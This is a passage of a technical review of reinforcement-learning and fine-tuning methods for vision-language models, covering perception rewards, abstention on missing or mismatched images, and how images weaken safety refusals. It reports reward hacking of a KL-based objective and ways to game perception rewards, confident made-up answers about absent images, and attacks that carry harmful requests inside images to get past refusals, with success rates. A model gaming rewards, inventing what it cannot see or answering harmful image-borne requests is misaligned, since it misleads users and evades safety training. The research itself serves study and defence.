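A model can caption a picture correctly at the start of its reasoning and still go wrong 200 words later. Tian and colleagues studied this by interrupting three open reasoning models at punctuation marks and making them answer immediately. Accuracy rose during the first part of the reasoning and then levelled off. On HallusionBench and on MMStar, a test built from questions that need the picture, final accuracy was more than two points below the peak. Reinserting the image four times during the reasoning raised final accuracy by about 1.5 points.

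The study also reports how many errors were "recoverable", meaning that the model gave the right answer at some earlier stopping point. This definition is generous, because a model that switches between answers on a yes/no question will give the right one at some point. When Tian and colleagues used one fixed stopping point instead, they recovered between 4.5% and 8.8% of errors.

Their training method, vision-anchored policy optimisation (VAPO), tests the model's perception at many points in its reasoning:

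1. GPT-5 looks at each training image, without the question, and writes 20 short claims about it, ten true and ten false.
2. The model being trained writes five rollouts, as in ordinary GRPO.
3. The training program cuts each rollout at 20 random places, appends a claim at each cut and makes the model answer yes or no.
4. A rollout whose final answer is correct earns a perception reward, which depends on how many claims the model judged correctly.

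Write $s_k = 1$ if the model judges claim $k$ correctly and 0 otherwise, $a_k$ for the position of the cut and $T$ for the length of the rollout. The perception reward is a weighted average:

$$R_{\text{perc}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = \exp\!\left(1.5\,\frac{a_k}{T}\right)$$

A claim at the very end counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the very beginning. The total reward for a correct rollout is the usual accuracy and format reward plus $0.1 \times R_{\text{perc}}$. Wrong rollouts get no perception reward, because otherwise the model could raise its score by barely reasoning.

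Training uses the yes/no answers only to measure whether the model can still judge the picture after its reasoning. The update changes the probability of the reasoning, favouring reasoning that scores well on this measure.

GRPO divides by the spread of scores within each group, so the perception reward can have a large effect despite its weight of 0.1. Suppose all five rollouts are correct and earn perception rewards of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. Their total rewards differ by at most 0.04, yet their advantages run from −1.41 to +1.41. Ordinary GRPO would learn nothing from this group because all five rollouts would receive the same reward. Some of VAPO's benefit could therefore come from having more groups to learn from, regardless of what the additional reward measures.

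A control experiment by Tian and colleagues is evidence against that explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 5,000 examples and averaged its scores on six benchmarks. GRPO reached 49.0 and VAPO 52.5. When they replaced VAPO's claims with ones that relied more on outside knowledge or logic than on looking at the image, the average was only 49.8. Those claims would also separate tied rollouts, so most of VAPO's gain does seem to depend on the visual content of its claims.

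They also checked whether the claims merely acted as extra training data. Adding five claims per image to the training set as ordinary questions raised GRPO's score from 49.0 to 49.3, while using five per image as VAPO's checkpoints raised the score to 51.0.

In the full training run, the average over ten benchmarks was 51.5 with GRPO and 55.9 with VAPO. Tian and colleagues say that VAPO is particularly effective on vision-intensive tasks, but they base this on a comparison with other groups' models. Against their own GRPO run, VAPO gained 5.0 points on the six mathematics and logic benchmarks and 3.5 on the four general ones. The smaller gain on the general benchmarks does not refute their account, because better perception can help with a geometry diagram as much as with a photograph. But an improvement in perception can't be inferred from the scores alone.

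A model could game the perception reward by listing visible details in its reasoning and then checking the claims against its own text. GPT-5 writes the claims without seeing the question, which makes this harder. When the claims were written to fit the question, the average fell from 52.5 to 50.6. VAPO's reasoning was also no longer than Vision-R1's (284 tokens against 291), so there is no sign of long lists of details.

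Tian and colleagues also tried a more direct reward, the share of the model's attention that goes to image tokens. This raised the average across six benchmarks from 51.6 to 51.8, compared with 56.0 for VAPO under the same conditions, so a model can attend more to image tokens without making better use of them.

### Penalising the false words

VAPO can show that one rollout was better than another, but it can't identify which sentences in a rollout were false. Min and colleagues built Perceval to find such errors. It is a process reward model, which judges the steps of an answer as well as its end. Perceval takes the image, the question and the model's response, checks each claim about the image against the picture, and returns the exact words that are wrong.

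To train Perceval, they had an open model answer questions, mostly about finding small objects in large images, and used Gemini-2.5-Pro to mark the hallucinations in its answers. Perceval learned to reproduce those marks. During reinforcement learning, it then adjusts GRPO's advantage for every token separately:

$$A'_{i,t} = A_i - \alpha\, m_{i,t}\, |A_i|$$

Here $m_{i,t}$ is 1 if token $t$ is in a passage that Perceval marked and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty.

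In the rectangle example, the lucky rollout had an advantage of +1.73. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the misread "3" now gets +0.87 and the rest of the rollout keeps +1.73. In a failed rollout with an advantage of −0.58, a misread number gets −0.87. The formula corrects only part of the original problem. Because $\alpha$ cannot exceed 1, a false claim in a successful rollout can lose its credit but is never penalised. The rollout that read both sides correctly and then made an arithmetic error still has its correct readings penalised, with an advantage of −0.58.

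Min and colleagues applied Perceval only to perception questions and used plain GRPO for the rest, including mathematics. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the average gain over GRPO was about 4% on visual search, 3% on mathematics and charts, and 1% on perception-intensive reasoning. Mathematics improved even though Perceval was not used on those questions. The headline result for visual search is less solid than it looks, because V*, a test of finding small objects, has only 191 images across two kinds of question. Accuracy on its position questions rose from 86.95% to 90.43%, a difference of three or four answers.

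A model can avoid this penalty by making fewer or vaguer claims about the picture. The final-answer reward limits this, since the model needs some details to solve the problem, but it can still drop any that the question doesn't require. Perceval may also miss the errors that matter most, because it is built on Qwen2.5-VL, like the models it supervises, and could share their blind spots.

### Building the image into the objective

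Wang and colleagues' perception-aware policy optimisation (PAPO) compares the probabilities that the model gives the same tokens with the original image and with a damaged one, so it needs no captions, claims or checker. After the model writes a rollout, the training program recomputes the probability of its tokens with the damaged image $\tilde v$, in which it has blacked out a random 60% of the patches. If the answer depends on the picture, it should become less likely.

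The objective adds three terms to GRPO:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{PAPO}} = \mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}} + \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, v)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \tilde v)\big) - \eta_1 H\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, v)\big] - \eta_2 H\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \tilde v)\big]$$

The first new term rewards the model for giving different probabilities with the full image and the damaged one. Training usually keeps a KL divergence small, as GRPO does with the divergence from the reference model, but here it tries to increase the divergence. The weight $\gamma$ is small, 0.01 or 0.02. $H$ is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Wang and colleagues added the last two terms, which keep entropy down with both images, because some runs broke down without them.

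The new KL term measures how much the model's answer depends on the image, not whether the answer is correct. Suppose that, for the kitchen photograph, a model gives "two" a probability of 70% and "three" 30%, and with most of the picture blacked out it gives "two" 10% and "three" 90%. The divergence is 1.03. Swapping the two words everywhere would give "three", the wrong count, a probability of 70% with the full photograph. The divergence would still be 1.03, so PAPO's image term would reward both cases equally. Only GRPO's reward for the final answer separates them, so the combined objective still relies on the question being hard to answer correctly by luck.

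How the image is damaged matters, as it did for image preferences in DPO. When Wang and colleagues blacked out the whole image, the 3-billion-parameter model's average rose only from 47.9% to 48.5%. They suggest that this comparison teaches the model to react to the presence of a picture, whatever is in it. Blacking out the most salient objects also worked less well than blacking out random patches.

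### How much did PAPO gain?

Wang and colleagues report relative improvements of 4.4% to 17.5%. In percentage points, and with the additional comparisons from their appendix, the results look like this:

| Model | Baseline | Baseline average | PAPO average | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | GRPO | 47.9% | 49.9% | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GRPO | 58.8% | 61.7% | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (thinking) | GRPO | 46.8% | 49.3% | 2.5 |
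| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | GRPO, no penalty for leaving the reference model | 50.2% | 53.2% | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GRPO, no penalty for leaving the reference model | 61.3% | 61.5% | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | DAPO | 52.4% | 55.2% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DAPO | 55.0% | 63.2% | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DAPO with an entropy term | 62.3% | 63.2% | 0.9 |

DAPO is a variant of GRPO that drops the penalty for diverging from the reference model and skips groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong. The 17.5% improvement comes from the comparison with DAPO at 7 billion parameters, where the baseline run collapsed late in training. Giving the baseline its own entropy term delayed the collapse and removed most of the difference, leaving 0.9 points.

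The average gain over GRPO at 7 billion parameters also depends heavily on one of the nine scores, a test of counting objects in computer-generated scenes. Accuracy on that test rose from 73.9% to 89.8%, which accounts for about three fifths of the gain. The other eight scores rose by an average of 1.3 points. The DAPO baseline, which has no visual signal and had collapsed, scored 90.1% on the same counting test, so the model could count that well without PAPO's image term, even though a visual signal should improve counting.

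In another run, PAPO's entropy term was too weak, and training collapsed in its later stages. The resulting model still averaged 59.4%, above GRPO's 58.8%, but only because it scored 92.5% on counting. On the other eight scores, it averaged 1.7 points below GRPO.

The evidence from the smaller models is stronger. Qwen3-VL-2B already scored 80% on counting and gained half a point there, so nearly all of its improvement came from the other tests. The 3-billion-parameter model gained two to three points over all three baselines. PAPO's second pass with the damaged image increases training time per step by 19% for the 3-billion model and 42% for the 7-billion model.

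PAPO reportedly reduces perception errors by 30.5%. If 67% of errors are perceptual, total errors should fall by about 20%, provided the other kinds stay the same. But on the four benchmarks that supplied the 200 errors, the 3-billion-parameter model's average error rate fell from 55.2% to 54.0%, a relative fall of about 2%. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless other errors increased or the perception-error count covers only questions that the GRPO model had failed.

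A follow-up in the appendix has the second of these problems. Wang and colleagues took 60 questions on which the GRPO model had misread the image and gave them to the PAPO model. It got 41% right, also misread the image in 24% and made a different kind of error in 25%. But the tests sample answers at random, so the GRPO model would also have got some of these questions right on a second attempt. A fair comparison would include that second attempt and count the questions that only the GRPO model got right.

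### When the image term takes over

A KL divergence has no upper limit, so a model can keep increasing PAPO's image term long after this stops helping. Wang and colleagues call this hacking. With $\gamma = 0.04$, the 3-billion-parameter model's average fell to 34.4% even with the entropy terms. Without them, the 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at $\gamma = 0.02$. The collapsed model still began with text about the problem but drifted into irrelevant words and numbers. Its per-token divergence between the full and damaged images varied 8.4 times as much as a normal model's.

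That behaviour makes sense as a way to score highly, because an unpredictable string of tokens gives the model many chances to assign very different probabilities with and without the picture, and the KL term does not measure whether the tokens mean anything.

Wang and colleagues' printed formula for estimating the divergence could make this worse. It is $\rho - \log \rho - 1$, where $\rho$ is the token's probability with the full image divided by its probability with the damaged one. A ratio of 10 scores 6.7 and a ratio of 100 scores 94.4, so a few extreme tokens can outweigh the rest of the answer. The standard estimator for this divergence uses the inverse ratio, which would give 1.4 and 3.6. If their code follows the printed formula, it rewards extreme differences far too much.

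The entropy terms stop a model from raising the divergence by babbling, as happened in these runs, because babbling has high entropy. But they do not cap the divergence. A model that says "two" with 99% confidence when it sees the photograph and "three" with 99% confidence when it doesn't has very low entropy in both cases and a divergence of 4.5. Greater confidence in both cases would raise the divergence further.

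PAPO passed one check for indiscriminate use of images. Wang and colleagues added images of pure noise to text-only questions, which should lower the score of a model that has learned to react to any image. At 3 billion parameters, PAPO scored 40.7% and GRPO 39.3%; at 7 billion, PAPO scored 50.6% and GRPO 50.8%.

### Did anyone test for hallucination?

Only two of the four papers included a dedicated hallucination test. Wang and colleagues tested PAPO on reasoning, counting and reading text in images, but not specifically on hallucination. Min and colleagues used eight benchmarks, none of them dedicated to hallucination, although they take the gains on BLINK and MMStar, two tests of visual understanding, as a sign of fewer hallucinations. Tian and colleagues used HallusionBench and later ran PAPO's released model on it too.

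| Method | Model | Test | Before training | GRPO | With the visual signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption feedback, full method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | POPE | 84.4 | 83.6 | 88.7 |
| Caption feedback, full method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VideoHallucer | 46.5 | 42.3 | 50.8 |
| VAPO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | HallusionBench | 50.0 | 53.2 | 57.4 |
| VAPO | Qwen3-VL-8B | HallusionBench | 59.2 | 60.4 | 63.9 |
| PAPO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | HallusionBench | 50.0 | not tested | 55.6 |

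VAPO has the best evidence. On HallusionBench, it beat the same group's GRPO runs by 4.2 and 3.5 points on two generations of model. The benchmark's yes/no questions resemble VAPO's true-or-false claims, so familiarity with the format could explain some of the gain. But when Tian and colleagues trained GRPO on the claims as ordinary questions, VAPO with the same number of claims still scored higher, at 54.3 against 53.1.

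Without a matching GRPO run, PAPO's score of 55.6 is little evidence that its image term helps. VL-Rethinker, which was trained by reinforcement learning without an image term, scored 55.4 in the same comparison.

The two groups got conflicting results with plain GRPO. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, it lowered accuracy on both hallucination benchmarks, by 0.8 points on POPE and 4.2 points on VideoHallucer. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, it raised the HallusionBench score. The tests and training set-ups differ. Faulty labels and scoring code can produce a change as large as the POPE drop, but the VideoHallucer drop is harder to dismiss.

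In all these tests, the model answers questions. None of the four papers counts invented objects in free descriptions, where preference optimisation had its largest measured effect and where a model has the most room to invent objects unprompted.

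## Can a model be trained to say that it cannot see?

If a photograph fails to upload, a model should say so, but rewarding correct answers discourages this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains this effect in language models generally. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess sometimes earns a point, while "I don't know" never does. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviews give no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gives partial credit.

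GRPO with a verifiable reward has the same problem. Suppose the image is missing and the model generates eight rollouts. One guesses the right answer, six guess wrong, and one says that there is no image. If the right answer earns 1 point and every other reply earns 0, the right guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven replies get −0.38 each. Training then makes both the honest reply and the wrong guesses less likely.

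A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, abstention scores 0, and the model has a probability $p$ of being right, then answering pays only when

$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of $L = 1$, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with $L = 3$, only if it is more than 75% sure. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) In the example above, a penalty of 1 raises the honest reply's advantage to +0.90, and the advantages of the seven guesses sum to −0.90. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the threshold in the instructions so that the model can adapt to how serious a mistake would be.

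This kind of penalty doesn't ensure that a model will mention a missing image. In the missing-image study by Asadi and colleagues, GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of MicroVQA's questions correctly without the pictures. With a penalty of 0.5, answering raises the expected reward whenever the chance of being right is above 33%, so the model would still score higher by answering. Some questions make the answer so obvious that this would be true even with a penalty of 9. The answer would probably be right, but the user would wrongly believe that the model had examined the slide. A reward for visual questions therefore has to depend on whether the image supports the answer, as well as whether the answer is correct.

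### Four reasons not to answer

Abstention means saying that the image is missing, unreadable or insufficient instead of answering. The most useful reply depends on what went wrong:

- If no image arrived, the model should say so and ask the user to send it again.
- If the user asks about mugs but has attached a photograph of a garden, the model should say what the picture shows.
- If an invoice is too blurred to read in places, the model should say which parts it cannot read and answer what it can from the rest.
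- If the kitchen photograph is clear but the user asks whether the mugs are dishwasher-safe, the model should say what information is missing.

Developers and researchers have published results from training models to handle missing, blank and mismatched images, and some unanswerable questions about clear images. None of the work discussed here trains a model to abstain when an image is unreadable.

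The opposite mistake is false abstention, which means declining to answer although the image supports an answer. (This is separate from over-refusal, which concerns safety.)

### What OpenAI did about missing images

OpenAI tested its models on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers, with all the images removed. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 with thinking. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), lists the same results as "deception" rates of 0.87 and 0.09.

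The system card also describes training aimed at this problem. OpenAI gave the model tasks it could not complete, including requests with important content such as an image removed, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do them. Training that rewards only correct answers would give no reward for that admission.

OpenAI's comparison doesn't show how much of the drop from 87% to 9% came from this training, because the two models differ in other ways. The test also closely resembles the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, a broader set of underspecified and unanswerable questions, GPT-5 with thinking abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have abstained, compared with 44% for o3. The published results don't include a rate of false abstention, such as how often GPT-5 says that an image is missing when it isn't.

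### Why did Stanford measure much higher rates?

The Stanford study also tested GPT-5, and the frontier models in that study averaged more than 60%. Asadi and colleagues don't state GPT-5's own rate in the text, but they describe the rates as consistently high for every model. Neither group explains the gap between the two results, which could be due to several differences between the tests.

The questions are very different. A question about a value in a particular chart gives the model few clues to the answer, so the missing image is hard to overlook. Stanford's questions were short and open, and many had a likely answer. When asked to interpret a missing chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a standard report of a healthy chest. OpenAI's training may also have taught the model to notice missing content only in requests like its training tasks, and not in a one-line question about an X-ray.

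OpenAI's figure is for GPT-5 with thinking, while the Stanford tests included versions with reasoning switched off. The Stanford rates also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

Grading could explain some of the gap. OpenAI counted responses that it classified as deceptive, whereas Stanford counted any answer without a caveat. But many of the answers that Stanford published are obvious inventions, so the questions and settings probably mattered more. Running the same version of GPT-5 on both sets of questions, with both graders, would settle this. Until then, OpenAI's 9% is best read as a result for chart questions, not as GPT-5's general rate of inventing images.

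### Training on blank and mismatched images

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to the usual training data, which always pair a question with the right image. Nothing in such data teaches the model what to do when the image is missing or wrong. A model that ignores images also pays only a small price in training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ignores image}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

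The left side is the extra loss of the best model that never uses the image. The right side is the information that the image $V$ adds about the answer $A$ once the question $Q$ is known. If the question's wording already makes the answer predictable, the extra loss is close to zero.

Their method, TIDE, has two stages:

1. The first trains only the connector. For each question, the program compares five sets of images, one of which is correct, and adjusts the connector so that the correct set matches the question best. The model writes no answers at this stage.
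2. The second is supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 questions, each shown with its correct image, an all-black image, a wrong image from the same domain and an image from another domain. For the correct image, the model learns to give the usual answer. For the other three, it learns to say that the image is blank or doesn't show what the question asks about.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 new questions, again with four versions of each. The questions came from ten domains, including chest X-rays, documents and video frames. GPT-5.5 judged the replies, using captions of the images that the models were given. An answer to a blank or wrong image counted as ungrounded unless it pointed out the problem or, for a wrong image, described what that image showed.

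They applied the method to ten open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and repeated the training for three of them, which gave 15 configurations. The share of ungrounded answers was between 45.0% and 88.2% before training and between 2.9% and 18.1% afterwards. It fell in every configuration. The averages for four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B show where errors remained:

| Image shown | Error | Before | After |
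|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Ungrounded answer | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| From another domain | Ungrounded answer | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, from the same domain | Ungrounded answer | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | False abstention | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Wrong images from the same domain are hard to recognise because two chest X-rays, for example, look much alike. The two human annotators disagreed about 46 of 140 replies to such images, compared with 13 of 140 replies to blank ones. Training can't solve every case. If a doctor asks whether an X-ray shows a fracture, another patient's X-ray may contain no sign that it is the wrong one, so the hospital's software would have to check the patient's identity.

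The blank image also differs slightly from a missing one, because the model still receives a black picture, whereas Stanford and OpenAI sent no image at all.

### The price in false abstentions

False abstention averaged 14.8% but varied widely between runs. It ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which differed only in random seed. One run of InternVL3-8B declined to answer questions about 44.3% of valid images, and its accuracy on valid images fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. This run also had the lowest rate of ungrounded answers, 2.9%, which is the best figure in the headline range, but the model would be frustrating to use.

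Even at the average rate, the training might not be worthwhile if most images arrive intact. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 uploads are blank. At the average rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the training would prevent about 74 ungrounded answers and cause about 1,200 extra false abstentions. A hospital might accept that, but the developer of an app that identifies houseplants probably wouldn't.

Developers can adjust the balance between false abstentions and ungrounded answers after training. Ahmed and colleagues made the first word of a refusal less likely, which reduced one run's false abstentions from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised its ungrounded answers from 6.0% to 10.3%. Much of the difference between runs therefore seems to come from each model's threshold for abstaining.

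A separate program can also block answers when the image and question don't match. For the same run of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a detector based on SigLIP, a model that matches images to text, left 6.0% of ungrounded answers, the same as the trained model, with slightly fewer false abstentions (25.8%). However, the trained model answered 45.4% of valid questions correctly, compared with 38.4% for the original model with the detector. Instructing the original model to abstain when necessary left 7.0% of ungrounded answers but caused false abstentions on 38.0% of valid images.

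### Which examples teach a model to abstain?

Ahmed and colleagues repeated the second stage with different training examples and tested each version on 500 questions. The first three numeric columns show the share of ungrounded answers.

| Training examples for Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Blank | Same domain | Another domain | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Correct images | 100.0% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
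| Correct and blank images | 0.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| Correct images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| All four kinds of image | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

Fine-tuning a model on correct images alone made the problem much worse, because the model learned to answer every time. Adding blank images taught it to recognise only blank images. Teaching it to decline unanswerable questions about valid images helped little when the image was blank or wrong. To handle all these situations, a model apparently needs training examples of each.

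The first stage of TIDE contributes less than its theory suggests. On its own, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate of ungrounded answers from 45.0% to 72.6%, while the second stage alone reduced it to about 6% in the smaller test. Ahmed and colleagues prove that one version of the first stage rules out models that ignore the image, but training with that version left the rate almost unchanged. They used a different version in the main experiment.

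The training also reduced ungrounded answers on MMStar, from 38.0% to 5.2%, with almost no change in accuracy. It barely changed the HallusionBench score (56.2% before, 56.7% after), so learning to reject invalid images did not help the model read valid ones. Humans who checked a sample agreed with only about 60% of the judge's verdicts that an answer was ungrounded, so the judge was too strict and the true rates are probably lower both before and after training.

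### Images that are hard to read

Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested three frontier vision-language models on 2,079 examples, many of which they had made unanswerable. The models abstained when the image or text evidence was absent, but tried to make sense of evidence that was degraded or contradictory. Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that better prompts won't be enough and that models need training in abstention.

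Ahmed and colleagues tested their models on blurred images, though they hadn't trained on them. As they blurred valid images, the abstention rate of the model with both stages of training rose from 29.2% to 63.0%. This is a good sign, but the test doesn't show whether the model abstained on the right questions. For example, a blurred invoice may have a legible company name but an unreadable total. Rejecting the whole invoice is safer than inventing the total, but less useful than reading out the name and asking for a sharper photograph.

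### Clear images that don't settle the question

The closest training results for images are in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026). The paper used multiple-choice questions with no valid answer, for which the correct response was "none of the above". The image didn't fit the question, the options didn't fit the question, or the right option was missing. Some of these questions have the wrong image, and none is quite like the dishwasher question, where the image belongs with the question but lacks the information needed to answer it.

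Zhang started with a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B that had already learned to answer such questions. Fine-tuning it to abstain raised the share of invalid questions it correctly declined from 54.6% to 87.5%. In a test of 5,626 ordinary questions, the fine-tuned model no longer correctly answered 140 that it had previously got right, but it corrected 33 earlier mistakes. Those corrections partly offset the losses, so overall accuracy fell by only 1.9 points.

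Zhang's alternative leaves the model unchanged and adds a small classifier that can replace its answer with "none of the above". With a cautious threshold, the system correctly declined 74.1% of the invalid questions and lost eight correct answers. With the default threshold, it declined 92.2% and lost 298. This method only works when the question offers a suitable option, so it wouldn't work for free-form descriptions. Zhang also cites SAVOR, which adds abstention to the reward in reinforcement learning.

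*Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter text model on a problem closer to the dishwasher question. About half of its supervised examples are answerable and half are unanswerable, so that the model doesn't become biased towards answering or declining. For the unanswerable ones, the model learns to decline, then ask a clarifying question or name the missing information. GRPO training follows. The same approach would teach a model shown the kitchen photograph to say that it can't tell whether the mugs are dishwasher-safe and ask for a picture of the label underneath.

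## Why do images and reasoning training weaken a model's refusals?

A model should refuse some requests even when it can read the image clearly, because an answer would help someone do harm. The language model inside a vision-language model has usually learned to refuse such requests in text before it is connected to an image encoder. Attaching an image to a harmful question can make the model much less likely to refuse, and so can training it to reason at length.

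### The same question with an image attached

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, measured the effect of the image alone. They used VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful questions, each paired with a harmless picture that isn't needed to answer it. They replaced the picture with a blank image or a written caption, or removed it. The table shows how often three open models gave an unsafe answer.

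| Model | Original image | Blank image | Caption only | No image or caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.5% | 56.9% | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.8% | 38.5% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| ShareGPT4V | 57.1% | 52.4% | 5.3% | 4.1% |

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, a blank image caused 92% of the increase that the original pictures caused, so their content hardly mattered. Each model had the same weights in all four conditions. Training therefore cannot have caused the gap by damaging the model's refusals in general, because the model still refused almost every question asked as text.

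The likely reason is that image tokens are unlike anything in the safety training. The connector's output need not resemble any word's vector. Liu and colleagues found that the model's internal state at the end of the prompt fell in a clearly different region when the prompt included an image, even a blank one. Safety training had taught the model to refuse when its internal state was one that text produces, and those refusals did not carry over to the states that images produce.

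Shifting the states back towards the text region, with no further training, cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe answers from 61.5% to about 3%. This is stronger evidence than the difference in states alone, since any two kinds of input produce different states. The model's scores on two ordinary benchmarks fell by only about two points, so it had not started refusing everything.

*Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) reports that models whose image and text vectors lie further apart give more unsafe answers. The gap appears in pretraining and persists through fine-tuning. Its link to unsafe answers is a correlation across a few open models, which differ in other ways too.

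The size of the effect depends on the prompts. On 330 prompts designed to get round refusals, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 12.7% without an image and 21.5% with one. The model was already less reliable on the text of these prompts alone, so adding an image increased unsafe answers by less.

### What visual fine-tuning does to refusals in text

Training a model to answer questions about images can also weaken its refusals of text-only requests. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, compared LLaVA-1.5-7B with Vicuna-7B, the language model it was built from. They used XSTest, which has 200 harmful questions and 250 harmless ones that sound harmful, such as how to "shoot a photo".

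Vicuna answered 9.5% of the harmful questions and LLaVA answered 26.5%. But LLaVA also answered more of the harmless ones, 91.2% against 74.0%, so over-refusal fell. The difference between the two rates was 64.5 points for Vicuna and 64.7 for LLaVA. Visual fine-tuning seems to have made the model more willing to answer everything, without making it worse at telling harmful questions from harmless ones. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA and another open model, MiniGPT-v2, changed in the same direction, with a larger rise on harmless questions than on harmful ones. (The scoring program counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as an answer, so these rates are approximate.)

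Harmful examples in the training data explain part of the change. A safety classifier flagged 247 items in LLaVA's data, including sexual material and prompts for bypassing refusals. When Zong and colleagues retrained the 7-billion-parameter model without these items, it answered 22.5% of the harmful questions, more than twice Vicuna's rate. The 13-billion-parameter model dropped from 10.0% to 6.5%, close to the 5.5% for its underlying language model. The classifier probably missed some harmful items, but ordinary visual examples may also weaken refusals, because the right response to them is nearly always to answer.

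### Tests that put the harm in the picture

MM-SafetyBench (2023) moves the harmful part of a request from the text into an image, which contains an illustration, written words or both. It has 5,040 examples in 13 scenarios. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives attack success rates, the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer, for the benchmark's questions about illegal activity. LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate was 22.7% with illustrations and 79.4% with written words. Janus-Pro-7B, a newer open model, had higher rates of 36.1% and 97.9%. Reading text in images makes a model more useful, but it also lets a harmful request reach the model in a form that its refusals may not cover.

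Zong and colleagues (2024) built VLGuard, a dataset with 2,000 images for safety training and 1,000 for testing. The test includes harmful images, harmless images with harmful instructions, and harmless images with harmless instructions, which check for over-refusal. All ten models they tested often answered when they should have refused. Later studies still use the training images as safety data.

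Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, found that many of these tests are flawed because the text reveals the harm without the image. For example, a picture of gambling may come with a question that mentions an online gambling site. They had a safety classifier judge the examples in four test sets with and without the images. In VLSafe, the classifier labelled 91.35% of the image-and-question pairs harmful, and 91.08% were also labelled harmful from the question alone. The gap was below one percentage point in all four sets.

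A model can pass such a test by reading the question and ignoring the picture, just as it can pass some visual benchmarks without the images. After safety fine-tuning on text alone, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave safe answers to 99.6% of VLSafe's questions. With image-and-text examples, it reached 96.0%. Text-only training therefore looked sufficient. (The flaw does not affect Liu and colleagues' experiment, which needed questions that were already harmful without the picture.)

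VLSBench has 2,241 image-question pairs in which the question is neutral and the danger comes from the image. GPT-4o judged the answers and counted either a refusal or a proper warning as safe.

| Model | Safe answers before safety training | After training on text | After training on images and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.6% | 14.0% | 21.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 8.7% | 14.7% | 28.0% |
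| Qwen2-VL-7B | 13.8% | 67.4% | 78.4% |

Training with images worked better for all three models, which supports Hu and colleagues' criticism of the older tests. But text-only training gave Qwen2-VL 83% of the improvement, so a capable model can apply much of what it learns from text to dangers in pictures. The two kinds of training also used different datasets, so the images may not account for all of the difference in results.

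VLSBench contains only dangerous pairs, so a model that attached a warning to every answer would get a perfect score. The training seems to have done more than teach the models to spot danger, because Qwen2-VL's score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability, fell from 53.8 to 46.5 after text-only training and to 30.3 after training with images.

### When the text and the image are each harmless

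Some text and images are harmless separately but dangerous in combination. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced SIUO, a test for these cases. In one example, the picture shows the ground seen from a rooftop, and the user asks for encouragement to explore new worlds. Together, these suggest that the user may be thinking of jumping. A good answer would try to dissuade the user and offer support, since a bare refusal would be of little help.

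The main test has 167 cases written by people across nine areas, including self-harm, dangerous behaviour and privacy. Human judges rated 53.3% of GPT-4V's answers safe, the best result among 15 models. The median for the others was 23.7%. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores describe an early stage of the technology.

Safety training on obviously harmful requests helps a model little here, because there is no forbidden word or object to recognise. The SIUO researchers labelled each case by which of three abilities it requires: combining the picture with the text, knowing the relevant facts or norms, and working out what could happen next. These labels show which kinds of case are hard, but not whether a model failed because it misread the picture.

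### Failing to see or failing to judge

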